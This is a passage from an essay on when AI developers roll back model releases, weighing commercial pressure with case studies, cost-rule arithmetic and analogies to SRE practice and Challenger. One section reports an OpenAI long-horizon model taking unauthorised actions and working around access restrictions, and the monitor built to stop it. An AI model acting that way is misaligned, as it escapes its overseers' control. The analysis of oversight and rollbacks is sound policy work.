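When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it also retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

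OpenAI reversed its decision within days. Windows Central's *OpenAI Brings Back GPT-4o for Paid Users* (2025) points to 8 August, while Platformer reports that Altman announced the return on Sunday 10 August. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates the announcement to Tuesday 12 August. The reports probably describe different steps. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, subscribers at first had to switch on a setting to see the older models, and OpenAI then made GPT-4o available by default to all paying users. Free users stayed on GPT-5.

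OpenAI partially reversed its decision by reinstating GPT-4o to satisfy customers, while GPT-5 remained the main model. No account mentions a criterion set in advance, such as a number of complaints or cancellations. OpenAI had a direct commercial interest in the reversal, because people were cancelling subscriptions that cost $20 or $200 a month, as the title of *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) suggests. But keeping an older model running took computing capacity, which *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* describes OpenAI as struggling to balance against what users wanted. Altman called the abrupt removal "a mistake".

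In August 2025, commercial pressure favoured bringing back the old version, GPT-4o, which was probably less safe than GPT-5. Discussions of such pressure usually assume that it favours keeping the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, working with psychiatrists at Stanford University, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. A rollback criterion that counted complaints or cancellations would also have supported the return to GPT-4o, because it would have measured how much people liked each version, which was a poor guide to whether it was good for them.

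Altman promised "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again. By late 2026 OpenAI was announcing retirements ahead of time and keeping to them despite protests. In November it set 23 December as the date on which GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). OpenAI says it will "generally" retire models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones. Users again objected, and at least one said they would cancel. Having a rule in advance makes a retirement easier to defend, since OpenAI did not single out GPT-5.6. But "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the rule covers only the removal of old models, not the withdrawal of a new one that goes wrong.

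### Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025

The three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude in August 2025 lasted far longer than the GPT-4o update, even though Anthropic had much less reason to keep the changes that caused them, since no product launch depended on those changes. One bug was a routing error, another was a faulty setting that corrupted some answers, and the third came from a rewrite of the code that picks each next word.

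The routing error began on 5 August and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platform on 16 September. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because, once a message had gone to the wrong server, the system tended to send that user's later messages there too.

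Anthropic introduced the faulty setting on 25 August and rolled it back after eight days. It deployed the rewritten code on 26 August and reversed it for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, then for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar problems. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but Anthropic rolled back the change there too "out of an abundance of caution", which follows the SRE principle that reasonable suspicion is enough for a rollback.

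Detection took up most of this time. Anthropic relied on users' reports and on evaluations that it later called too noisy. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a change made that day to how the system distributed traffic. The change looked routine but was sending many more requests to the wrong servers.

An average quality score would miss the routing error because it affected few requests at first. If a misrouted request scored 20 points lower on a 100-point test, the average would fall by only 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests affected. It would fall by 3.2 points at the peak of 16%, but that came almost four weeks later. A count of requests sent to the wrong type of server could have revealed the problem on the first day, without anyone reading a conversation. But the company would have had to think of counting them, and a team that had thought of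 it might well have prevented the error. The stray Thai and Chinese characters would have been a better trigger for an automatic rollback.

Anthropic updated users during the investigation. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that engineers had found the causes and applied a remedy for each, and marked the incident resolved five days later. Willison noted in *Anthropic status* (2025) that Anthropic had separately reported faults affecting Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

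The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. It replaced the shortcut involved in the third bug with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and to run them continuously on the live service. It did not publicly specify what result would trigger a rollback.

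### The Claude Code postmortem of April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another long period of complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to changes in the product around the model. The model's weights and the API were unaffected. The 2025 reforms had focused on the machines and software that run Claude, but the new faults were in the instructions and settings that Claude Code gives it. Similarly, Cloudflare protected its software releases and then had outages caused by configuration.

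In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Before the release, Anthropic knew from internal tests that the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Medium effort also used less of a subscriber's allowance and presumably saved Anthropic computing power, though the company does not give that as a reason.

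Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the effort setting more visible, adding startup notices and a new way to select the level, but most users stayed on the default. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April, after 34 days.

A pre-committed criterion might have made more difference here than in any of Anthropic's other cases. The company had early complaints, knew the cause and could easily revert the change, but it had not decided how much intelligence it would give up for speed or how long it would try other remedies first. Before release, it could have committed to restoring the old default if, after two weeks, users on medium effort abandoned or repeated significantly more tasks than a comparison group on high effort. Anthropic might reasonably have chosen a different measure, but it would have had to set those limits in March.

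The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later step, so Claude lost its record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the change. Rolling back before diagnosing works only when engineers can tell which change to roll back, and this fault overlapped with the lower effort setting.

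The third change was the instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic removed as soon as a broader evaluation showed the 3% drop. This is the closest that either postmortem comes to a threshold, but Anthropic had not announced beforehand that a 3% drop would be enough for a rollback, and no one outside the company knows what it would have done about a 1% drop.

Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it will also use gradual rollouts and "soak periods", which keep the change in limited use for a while before it is released more widely. More employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code. These measures should produce earlier and better evidence, but Anthropic will still have to decide which changes might reduce intelligence and what result during a soak period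 should trigger a rollback. Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers, so the episode had a direct cost.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had not been generally released. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, so it was plainly valuable for research.

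During limited internal use, staff saw the model take actions that its users had not authorised, including working around restrictions on what it could reach. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, partly because they suited shorter tasks. In a long task, each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Because few people had access and OpenAI was monitoring their use, as in a canary release, it could pause the model before the problem spread further.

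OpenAI doesn't give a date for the pause or name the person who ordered it. It also doesn't mention setting a threshold in advance for the number or severity of incidents that would trigger a pause. The commercial cost was probably lower than it would have been for a public model, since no customers lost access, although researchers lost a powerful tool.

OpenAI then turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that tracks a whole task and can stop it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

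This is better evidence for a restart than a general statement of confidence, but OpenAI doesn't report having set a pass mark before the replay. "Considerably more" could describe an improvement from 40% to 70% or from 90% to 99%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model won't necessarily misbehave the same way each time, so a harmless replay could be due to chance. A criterion for restoring access would have to state how many replays to run and how many missed actions of each severity to allow.

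When the monitor stops a task, the user can review what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. This means that someone who wants the task finished decides whether to override the safeguard. A company faces a larger version of this conflict when it decides whether to roll back a profitable model. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

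### The government order on Claude Fable 5

A US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order took effect immediately and barred access by foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

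The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Anthropic restored general access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The suspension was much faster than any voluntary rollback, since nobody at Anthropic had to weigh the evidence against the launch of its newest product. It was also much broader than the order required, because the company couldn't separate the users the order covered from the rest.

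Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the evidence because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a newly discovered jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in that argument, but when an order follows no known criterion, a developer can't tell beforehand which findings will force it to withdraw a product or what it must show to restore it.

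Anthropic has started to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes to score each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. According to Anthropic, the technique that led to the suspension would score low on the first measure because it did not take users far beyond existing tools. Such a scale could give companies and governments common terms for discussing jailbreaks, but it is not yet a criterion for withdrawing a model, because Anthropic hasn't said how to combine the four scores or what total should lead to a suspension. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic commits only to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed the severity.

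### Autumn 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures in OpenAI's safety document. The error rates were still lower than those of the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

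Scores on OpenAI's health tests also fell. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder questions it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. The score on a mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the older score was about as uncertain, chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large.

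OpenAI released Luna even though its figures were worse, whereas GPT-4o's figures had looked good and some testers had objected. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since shorter and less flattering answers have real benefits and test results capture only part of what makes a chatbot useful. Shorter answers also cost less to produce, which matters for a product that most people use free. A criterion requiring a return to the old version after a clear rise in factual errors would have applied from the first day if the baseline was the update's immediate predecessor, but not if it was the August model, which the update outperformed. Four days after the update, Infobae described it as live and reported no rollback.

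OpenAI has been more willing to reverse changes to ChatGPT's appearance. In July 2026 it combined several modes in a redesigned app, then restored the familiar interface soon after users complained, according to Forristal's *The AI graveyard*. In the autumn it tried another merger of the Chat and Work modes, in a staged rollout that began with a small group of paying users. Some of the feedback it invited from them was very negative, according to TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*. The article mentions no level of dissatisfaction that would stop the rollout. People who volunteer feedback are a poor sample of users, and OpenAI would learn more by comparing how people use the product with and without the merged modes.

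OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for release. Withholding a model avoids the disruption users face when a developer withdraws one they already use.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that explanation. OpenAI released a successor within two months, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In late November, days after its stock market debut, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged "costly delays".

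### The cases compared

Developers don't have to announce rollbacks, so the public cases may not be typical. In the table, "none disclosed" means the company has not described a criterion it set before release.

| Case | Signal | Criterion beforehand | Who decided | Time taken | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Complaints online and internal monitoring, after testers' doubts | None disclosed | OpenAI, no individual named | 3 days to the prompt change, about 5 to the full rollback | Daily return rates favoured the update |
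| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | User protest and cancellations | None disclosed | OpenAI, with Altman announcing it | 1 to 5 days, in steps | Subscriptions against computing capacity |
| Claude infrastructure bugs, August–September 2025 | User reports | None disclosed | Anthropic, no individual named | 8 to 17 days for the dated rollbacks, 30 days to the routing fix | Little reason to keep the changes |
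| Claude Code changes, March–April 2026 | User reports, then a broader evaluation | None disclosed | Anthropic, no individual named | 34, 15 and 4 days | Speed and lower usage per task |
| OpenAI long-horizon model, 2026 | Unauthorised actions during monitored internal use | None disclosed | OpenAI, no individual named | Not disclosed | Research value, no customers affected |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers' report of a jailbreak | No agreed standard, according to Anthropic | US government; Anthropic extended the suspension to all users | Immediate suspension, 19 days to return | Newest product, three days after launch |
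| GPT-6 Luna update, October 2026 | Higher error rates in OpenAI's own tests | None disclosed | OpenAI kept the update | No rollback reported by 2 November | Shorter answers, which cost less to produce |

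## Whether commercial pressure calls for binding criteria

In several of these cases, the developer had money or customers at stake when it decided whether to reverse a change. That doesn't prove it decided badly. Anyone who thinks that commercial pressure calls for binding criteria has to defend four premises:

1. After release, the costs of reverting are immediate and fall on the decider, while the harms are delayed and fall partly on other people.
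2. The decider therefore tolerates more evidence of harm than they would have accepted beforehand.
3. The earlier standard is the better one.
4. A commitment can hold the decider to it.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. It is most convincing for harms that a developer can measure but its customers won't notice or mind. Its weakest point is that a company that can make a commitment can usually undo it.

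### Who pays for a rollback and who pays for waiting

Suppose the chatbot company's release manager is considering a rollback on the third day of a rollout. Reverting would cause problems that same afternoon. Customers would lose features they had just started using, engineers would drop other work, and the manager would have to explain the decision to executives who had announced the launch. The harm from waiting is harder to see. A user who stops taking a prescribed medicine on the chatbot's advice may fall ill weeks later without connecting the illness to the chatbot. The illness would also burden the user's family, and the manager may have another job by the time it appears.

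This kind of pressure doesn't require a profit motive. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes a widely accepted model of misconduct, in which self-interest or politics biases how people weigh costs and benefits. The model applies to any organisation that competes for scarce resources, such as a research institution that falsifies data to win grants. A non-profit AI laboratory that needed funding could face the same pressure.

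However, a bad release also hurts the company that keeps it, so the company has a strong commercial reason to revert early. Customers leave services they can't rely on, which is why McCoy and Forsgren (2020), in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, treat reliability as a product feature that earns revenue. Their example is Evernote, a note-taking app with 225 million users. One of its main databases failed about every six months, and each time no customer could create or synchronise notes. McCoy and Forsgren link these outages to cancelled subscriptions.

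Companies also pay for some failures under contract. In a service level agreement, a company promises customers a certain reliability and a remedy, such as a refund, if it falls short. In McCoy and Forsgren's survey, 31% of respondents who used service level objectives gave credits to all users after missing one, including users the outage hadn't affected. Lawsuits over injuries could cost far more. A company would presumably find it harder to defend itself if its own records showed that staff had known about a fault and left the release up.

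Delay also makes a rollback more expensive, because customers keep building on the new version. If a company expects to revert an update eventually, it saves money by doing so on the first day. Customers may accept updates more readily from a company known for quick rollbacks, because they expect it to withdraw bad ones soon. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days even though the usage figures were favourable.

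These incentives work only when customers notice a harm, dislike it and trace it to the company. Evernote's customers knew immediately that they couldn't save their notes, but many people enjoy being flattered by a model. The victims of a cyberattack that a model helped to plan may not be customers with a subscription to cancel. Through lost sales and lawsuits, the company therefore bears part of the harm, and how much depends on the kind of harm.

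### How much more evidence the decider waits for

The cost rule shows how much this matters. With costs of 2 units for a false alarm and 18 for a miss, the team in the earlier example rolled back at 15 failures in a day. Now suppose the decider bears the full cost of a needless rollback but only a third of the harm from a bad release, or 6 units. For that person, rolling back is cheaper only when

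p > 2 / (2 + 6) = 25%.

After 16 failures, p is 24.8%, which is just too low. After 17 it is about 40%, so the decider waits for 17.

| Share of the harm the decider bears | Rolls back when p exceeds | Failures needed in a day | Chance of missing a doubled rate that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 15 | 10% |
| Half | 18% | 16 | 16% |
| A third | 25% | 17 | 22% |
| A tenth | 53% | 18 | 30% |

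The decider who bears a third of the harm reduces their own expected loss per check from 0.21 units to 0.18 by waiting for 17 failures instead of 15. Everyone else's expected loss rises from 0.13 to 0.27, and the total rises from 0.34 to 0.45. A decider who was honest and read the evidence correctly could still do this if they applied the cost rule perfectly but counted only their own losses.

The gap widens if the decider also gives extra weight to the cost of reverting because it comes first. A decider who counts that cost double would revert only once p exceeded 4 / (4 + 6) = 40%, and would wait for 18 failures.

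Two or three failures is not much for a large service. Suppose a team keeps a running total and the decider bears a third of the harm, so the evidence must be three times as strong before they act. If the failure rate has doubled, this delays the rollback by an average of about seven hours with a canary of 500,000 conversations a day, and about two weeks with a canary of 10,000. A self-interested decider therefore does the most damage when evidence arrives slowly, as it does for rare or subtle harms.

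This calculation doesn't show that the decider's standard changes after release. A manager who bears a third of the harm on day three expected that share before the launch, and could have written 17 into the criterion from the start. To show that people tolerate more after release than they would have accepted before it, the argument must include some reason for them to change their minds.

### Time inconsistency

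Economists have identified one such reason, which applies even to decision-makers with no selfish motives. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that wants only what is best for society and understands the effects of its policies can still do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule. The plan that is best at the start may later stop being the best choice, which economists call time inconsistency.

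One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If the government would never pay for flood defences there, sensible people wouldn't build. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build, and the government pays for dams and levees. Patents have a similar problem. Once somebody has invented a product, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

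The mathematics is short. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period, π₂ the policy that the government chooses in the second, and S a measure of how well society does. When planning at the start, the government takes into account

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S).

This product is the benefit or harm that the later policy causes by changing people's earlier behaviour. By the second period, people have already acted, so a government choosing the best policy for that moment ignores the product. The two choices agree in general only if the product is zero. The problem arises even if people can't predict policy perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how the government will respond.

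An AI developer could have the same problem with business customers. It wants them to keep their products compatible with the old model until the new one has proved itself. Customers who expect the developer to hesitate over a rollback may not do this, and a false alarm then does more harm, say 8 units instead of 2. The cost rule now requires p to exceed 8 / (8 + 18) = 31%, so the developer waits for 17 failures. The developer in this case counts everybody's losses, and it is right to wait given what its customers have done. If it had convinced them beforehand that it would revert at 15 failures, more of them might have maintained compatibility, and reverting would have done less harm.

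Google faced this kind of dependence on Chubby, an internal service that coordinates its other systems. Chubby failed so rarely that teams came to rely on it completely, and their own services broke when it did fail. According to McCoy and Forsgren, Google now takes Chubby down deliberately in any quarter when real failures haven't lowered its reliability to the target. A developer could discourage the same kind of dependence by occasionally switching customers back to the old model for an hour, with notice.

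Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, separates time inconsistency from problems caused by greedy rulers or conflicting goals. This matters for rollbacks because the two kinds of problem need different remedies. A believable promise to customers can solve time inconsistency, but it doesn't make a manager care about harm to strangers. Time inconsistency also explains only cases in which people act on what they expect the developer to do, and someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot probably never thought about its rollback policy.

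### How NASA came to accept damage before the Challenger launch

A standard can also loosen gradually as people get used to warning signs. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. The cause was a booster rocket joint whose rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights damaged them, both organisations increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

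On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of one O-ring. By March 1984, NASA was willing to accept a predicted maximum loss of 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a laboratory test. That left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the predicted maximum, and never sealed. The backup ring behind it lost 0.032 inches but held.

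NASA had a rule for this situation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a launch constraint in July 1985. Under NASA's written definition, the problem should have prevented further launches until engineers resolved it or had sufficient reason to believe it wouldn't happen on the next flight. But Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did for six launches in a row. He told the Commission that the constraint meant reviewing the latest damage before each flight to see whether it was within past experience. Each damaged ring therefore widened the range of damage that NASA would accept next time.

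In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed the joint. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who first proposed closing it, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." NASA staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

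The night before the launch, Thiokol engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the rings, and managers rejected a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The managers had looked at temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and had seen no pattern. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. A criterion that specified this comparison in advance might have exposed the pattern. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe landing became a reason to relax the standard.

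One can object to using Challenger here because its managers may not have been trading safety for the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that she began by suspecting "amoral, calculating managers". After researching her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". The Commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know the recent history of the O-rings and would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

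If Vaughan is right, people's standards can slip without anyone calculating who would bear the consequences. That weakens the claim that commercial pressure is the cause, but the standards still drop. A written limit could help honest engineers notice that they have lowered their standards. It could also get the missing information to senior people, if crossing the limit alerted them automatically.

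There is less evidence about AI developers. None has disclosed a criterion that it set before a release, so outsiders cannot show that a developer later accepted a result it had planned to reject. Slow detection can also do as much damage as reluctance to roll back, as it did with Claude's infrastructure bugs. Anthropic's delay in restoring Claude Code's reasoning effort fits the premise better, but the company may simply have misjudged how much users minded.

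### Whether the earlier standard is better

A team may have good reasons to accept more evidence of failure after release before it rolls back. Suppose somebody discovers a serious security hole in the old version on day three, so that returning users to it could do 20 units of harm instead of 2. The cost rule then requires p to exceed 20 / (20 + 18) = 53%, and the team should wait for 18 failures instead of rolling back at its written threshold of 15.

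Some harms are also impossible to specify beforehand because nobody has thought of them. Even when a team chooses the right kind of harm to track, its metric may fail to detect it. Evernote first measured its reliability by sending a test request every minute and retrying once if it failed. This method took at least 75 seconds to register an outage, and when a faulty database kept failing and recovering, the error budget might not have changed at all. Evernote discovered the problem partly from complaints on Twitter, which the metric didn't count. Thousands of people complained about some outages Evernote considered small, while only a few complained about others it considered serious. It eventually switched to counting real users' requests. A rollback criterion based on the original metric would have kept bad releases in place.

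People can also learn to satisfy a metric without fixing the fault. If engineers know that a grader counts how often the chatbot endorses users' factual mistakes, they may train the chatbot to add a vague caveat that the grader accepts. The measured rate would fall, but users would get the same flattery with a disclaimer.

These objections show that a criterion isn't enough on its own, but most of them don't support leaving every decision until after release. A criterion can require a rollback when its threshold is met without forbidding one at other times. If an unforeseen harm appears, the manager can still revert on ordinary suspicion, as SRE practice recommends. The manager loses only the discretion to keep a release that has failed its test. Allowing both kinds of rollback makes false alarms somewhat more common, but it lets the team respond to harms that no metric covers.

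Gaming is also a problem for managers who use discretion, because they look at the same misleading figures. A company can make gaming harder by having a separate team run the grader on conversations that the model's developers haven't seen. It can also change the grader between releases.

New evidence in favour of keeping the release is harder to deal with, because someone who sees only a delayed rollback can't tell why the decider waited. A decider who bears a tenth of the harm waits for 18 failures before rolling back, and so does a conscientious one who has found a security hole in the old version. If the company requires the decider to write down what has changed since the threshold was set, other people can at least check whether the security hole exists, though they can't check a general feeling that 15 failures no longer seems so bad.

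Kydland and Prescott recommend comparing how different rules would perform and choosing one that does well overall, though they don't expect it to give the best answer every time. The alternative to a rollback criterion is a particular group of people deciding case by case with a product to protect. A rule will probably do better than they will where failures are common and easy to count, but probably not where the company trusts its metric so little that it expects to be wrong half the time.

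### Whether a commitment can hold

Commercial pressure can affect a decider before the release begins. An executive who bears a third of the harm and expects a profitable launch can ask for a threshold of 17 at the planning meeting. The team may then follow its criterion exactly and still produce the outcome the commitment was supposed to prevent, because committing in advance holds people to their earlier choice even if that choice was wrong.

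Others can object to a written threshold more easily than to one that exists only in a manager's head. A board member or outside reviewer can ask why the company chose 17 when its own cost estimates imply 15. People also have less reason to skew the threshold before a release, though this advantage is smaller if the company expects its new model to do poorly on a particular test.

Software teams have used written reliability targets, called service level objectives (SLOs), for years, so their experience ought to show whether people keep such commitments. In April 2020, McCoy and Forsgren published the results of Google's survey of 572 industry professionals, of whom 46%, or roughly 260, used SLOs. Of those who used them and answered the question, 90% said they took some action when a service missed its target. For 55%, the only response was internal and involved no disciplinary measures,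 which could mean anything from halting releases to holding a meeting.

The survey therefore doesn't show whether teams act on their error budgets, and McCoy and Forsgren acknowledge that they "did not explore error-budget usage or practices". The closest figure is that 12% of those with SLOs reviewed them after exceeding the budget, but a review might lead a team to fix its service or to lower the target. The answers are also self-reported, and only 7% of respondents were site reliability engineers.

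The report's two company histories are more revealing. At Schlumberger, which sells software to the oil and gas industry, a team that has used up or nearly used up its error budget stops releasing features for 30 days and works on reliability. That looks like a binding rule, though McCoy and Forsgren don't report how often a team has had to obey it. They say product managers were still getting used to it 18 months after the company adopted it.

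At Evernote, one database outage used 600% of the 30-day error budget, or about two hours and ten minutes of downtime against a 99.95% target. The overspending did not by itself trigger a repair. After several outages, the engineer responsible used the figures to persuade executives to pay for a new design, and a few months later the problem was gone. This is some evidence that a threshold can be useful without being binding, at least when a respected engineer argues for it and customers are complaining loudly.

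A company can also rewrite its own rule. McCoy and Forsgren advise teams to review their error budget policy if the budget runs out and the people involved disagree about applying the policy. A review may improve the policy, but it reopens the rule just when somebody wants to escape it. AI developers have changed larger commitments too. In 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development when it revised its safety policy.

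Kydland and Prescott propose two protections against this. Rules should be simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and changing them should be slow except in emergencies. They suggest, for instance, that Congress could pass monetary and tax rules that take effect only after two years. The chatbot criterion has a smaller delay of this kind, because amendments apply only to later releases. The company could still abandon the amendment procedure, but it would have to do so openly, and the executives who signed it would have to explain why. Mulloy faced no such obstacle at NASA, because he could waive the launch constraint he had imposed.

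The remaining difficulty is that a developer that reverts after every bad canary may lose customers during false alarms, while rivals that haven't made the same commitment keep theirs. A rollback is less of a competitive disadvantage than a long pause in development, because the developer can still sell last month's model. Suppose competition doubles the cost of a false alarm in the worked example, from 2 units to 4. The cost rule then raises the threshold from 15 failures to 16. Competition would have to make a false alarm about six times as costly to justify waiting for 18. A developer worried about its rivals can include that cost when it sets the threshold, before it knows which releases will need reverting.

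## Who may override a criterion, and on what terms

A company can account for every downside it foresees when it sets its threshold and still meet a case in which following the criterion would be a mistake. For example, someone might find a security hole in the old version on day three. A criterion with no exceptions would then send users back to a vulnerable program, but one that the release manager could ignore at will would only be advice. The company can instead let an authorised person override the criterion, meaning decide to act against it, and specify before the release what burden this person must accept for doing so.

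### A rule with a price for breaking it

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann analysed this arrangement in 1992, using central banks. A government wants low inflation but is tempted to push inflation up to create jobs. People expect this, so the government gets the inflation without the jobs. Appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does lowers average inflation, but the banker then does too little in a severe recession. In Lohmann's model, the government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a known penalty for using it. The gain from dismissal exceeds the penalty only in a crisis, so the government leaves the banker alone in ordinary years. The best penalty lies between zero, which would leave the banker with no independence, and infinity, which would leave the country stuck with the banker's policy in every emergency.

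The same reasoning suggests a price for overriding the chatbot criterion. Take a decider who bears the full 2 units of a needless rollback but only a third of the 18 units of harm from a bad release. By overriding a rollback, this person gains

(1 − p) × 2 − p × 6.

On a day with 15 failures, when the cost rule first recommends a rollback, p is 14.2% and the decider gains about 0.87 units by overriding, so any higher price deters the override. Even a decider who bore none of the harm would gain only 1.7 units, so a price of 2 units, the cost of one needless rollback, is enough to deter anyone in an ordinary case.

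Suppose the old version has the security hole, so returning users to it does 20 units of harm instead of 2. A decider who bears a third of the extra 18 units loses 2 + 6 = 8 units by reverting a sound release and gains about 6 by overriding. They therefore accept the penalty for overriding and keep the release, which is also better for users.

A company can't make its managers bear the harm an override causes, but it can require the board's approval, or a signed public explanation that gives the failure count and names the fact that justified the override. Either requirement is much more embarrassing to meet when the reason is weak. The burden has to fall on whoever wants the override, though. Having to take the matter to a chief technology officer, as in Google's example policy, is little deterrent if that officer also wants the release to stay. Mulloy faced no such burden when he issued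 his waivers at NASA.

Making a criterion too hard to override causes a different problem. If keeping a release takes a board vote, but the head of data engineering can declare the grader faulty in a single memo, people who want to keep the release will look for faults in the grader. The company could prevent this by having an engineer from outside the release team repeat the check.

### Who makes the price real

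A company can usually waive a penalty it has set for itself. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that such a commitment holds only if an audience is watching and can punish a breach. In her example, a couple who say yes in church in front of their relatives will find it much harder to claim a misunderstanding than a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him.

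Audiences differ in how well they can judge an excuse. Voters can remove a government, but most won't follow an explanation of why it had to break a monetary promise. Specialists will, but they are too few to decide an election. From 1973 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced an annual target for money supply growth. It regularly missed the target and explained why to the bankers, economists and wage negotiators who followed its work. According to Lohmann, its reputation did not suffer.

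A chatbot's users resemble the voters. They can cancel their subscriptions, but few could tell whether a company kept a faulty release because of a real security hole or because of a sales target. If the company only has to explain an override publicly, users may punish a justified override as heavily as an unjustified one, or ignore both. An informed reviewer who can inspect the security hole could excuse a justified override and object to an unjustified one, so the company should probably send a reviewer the evidence as well as publishing a summary.

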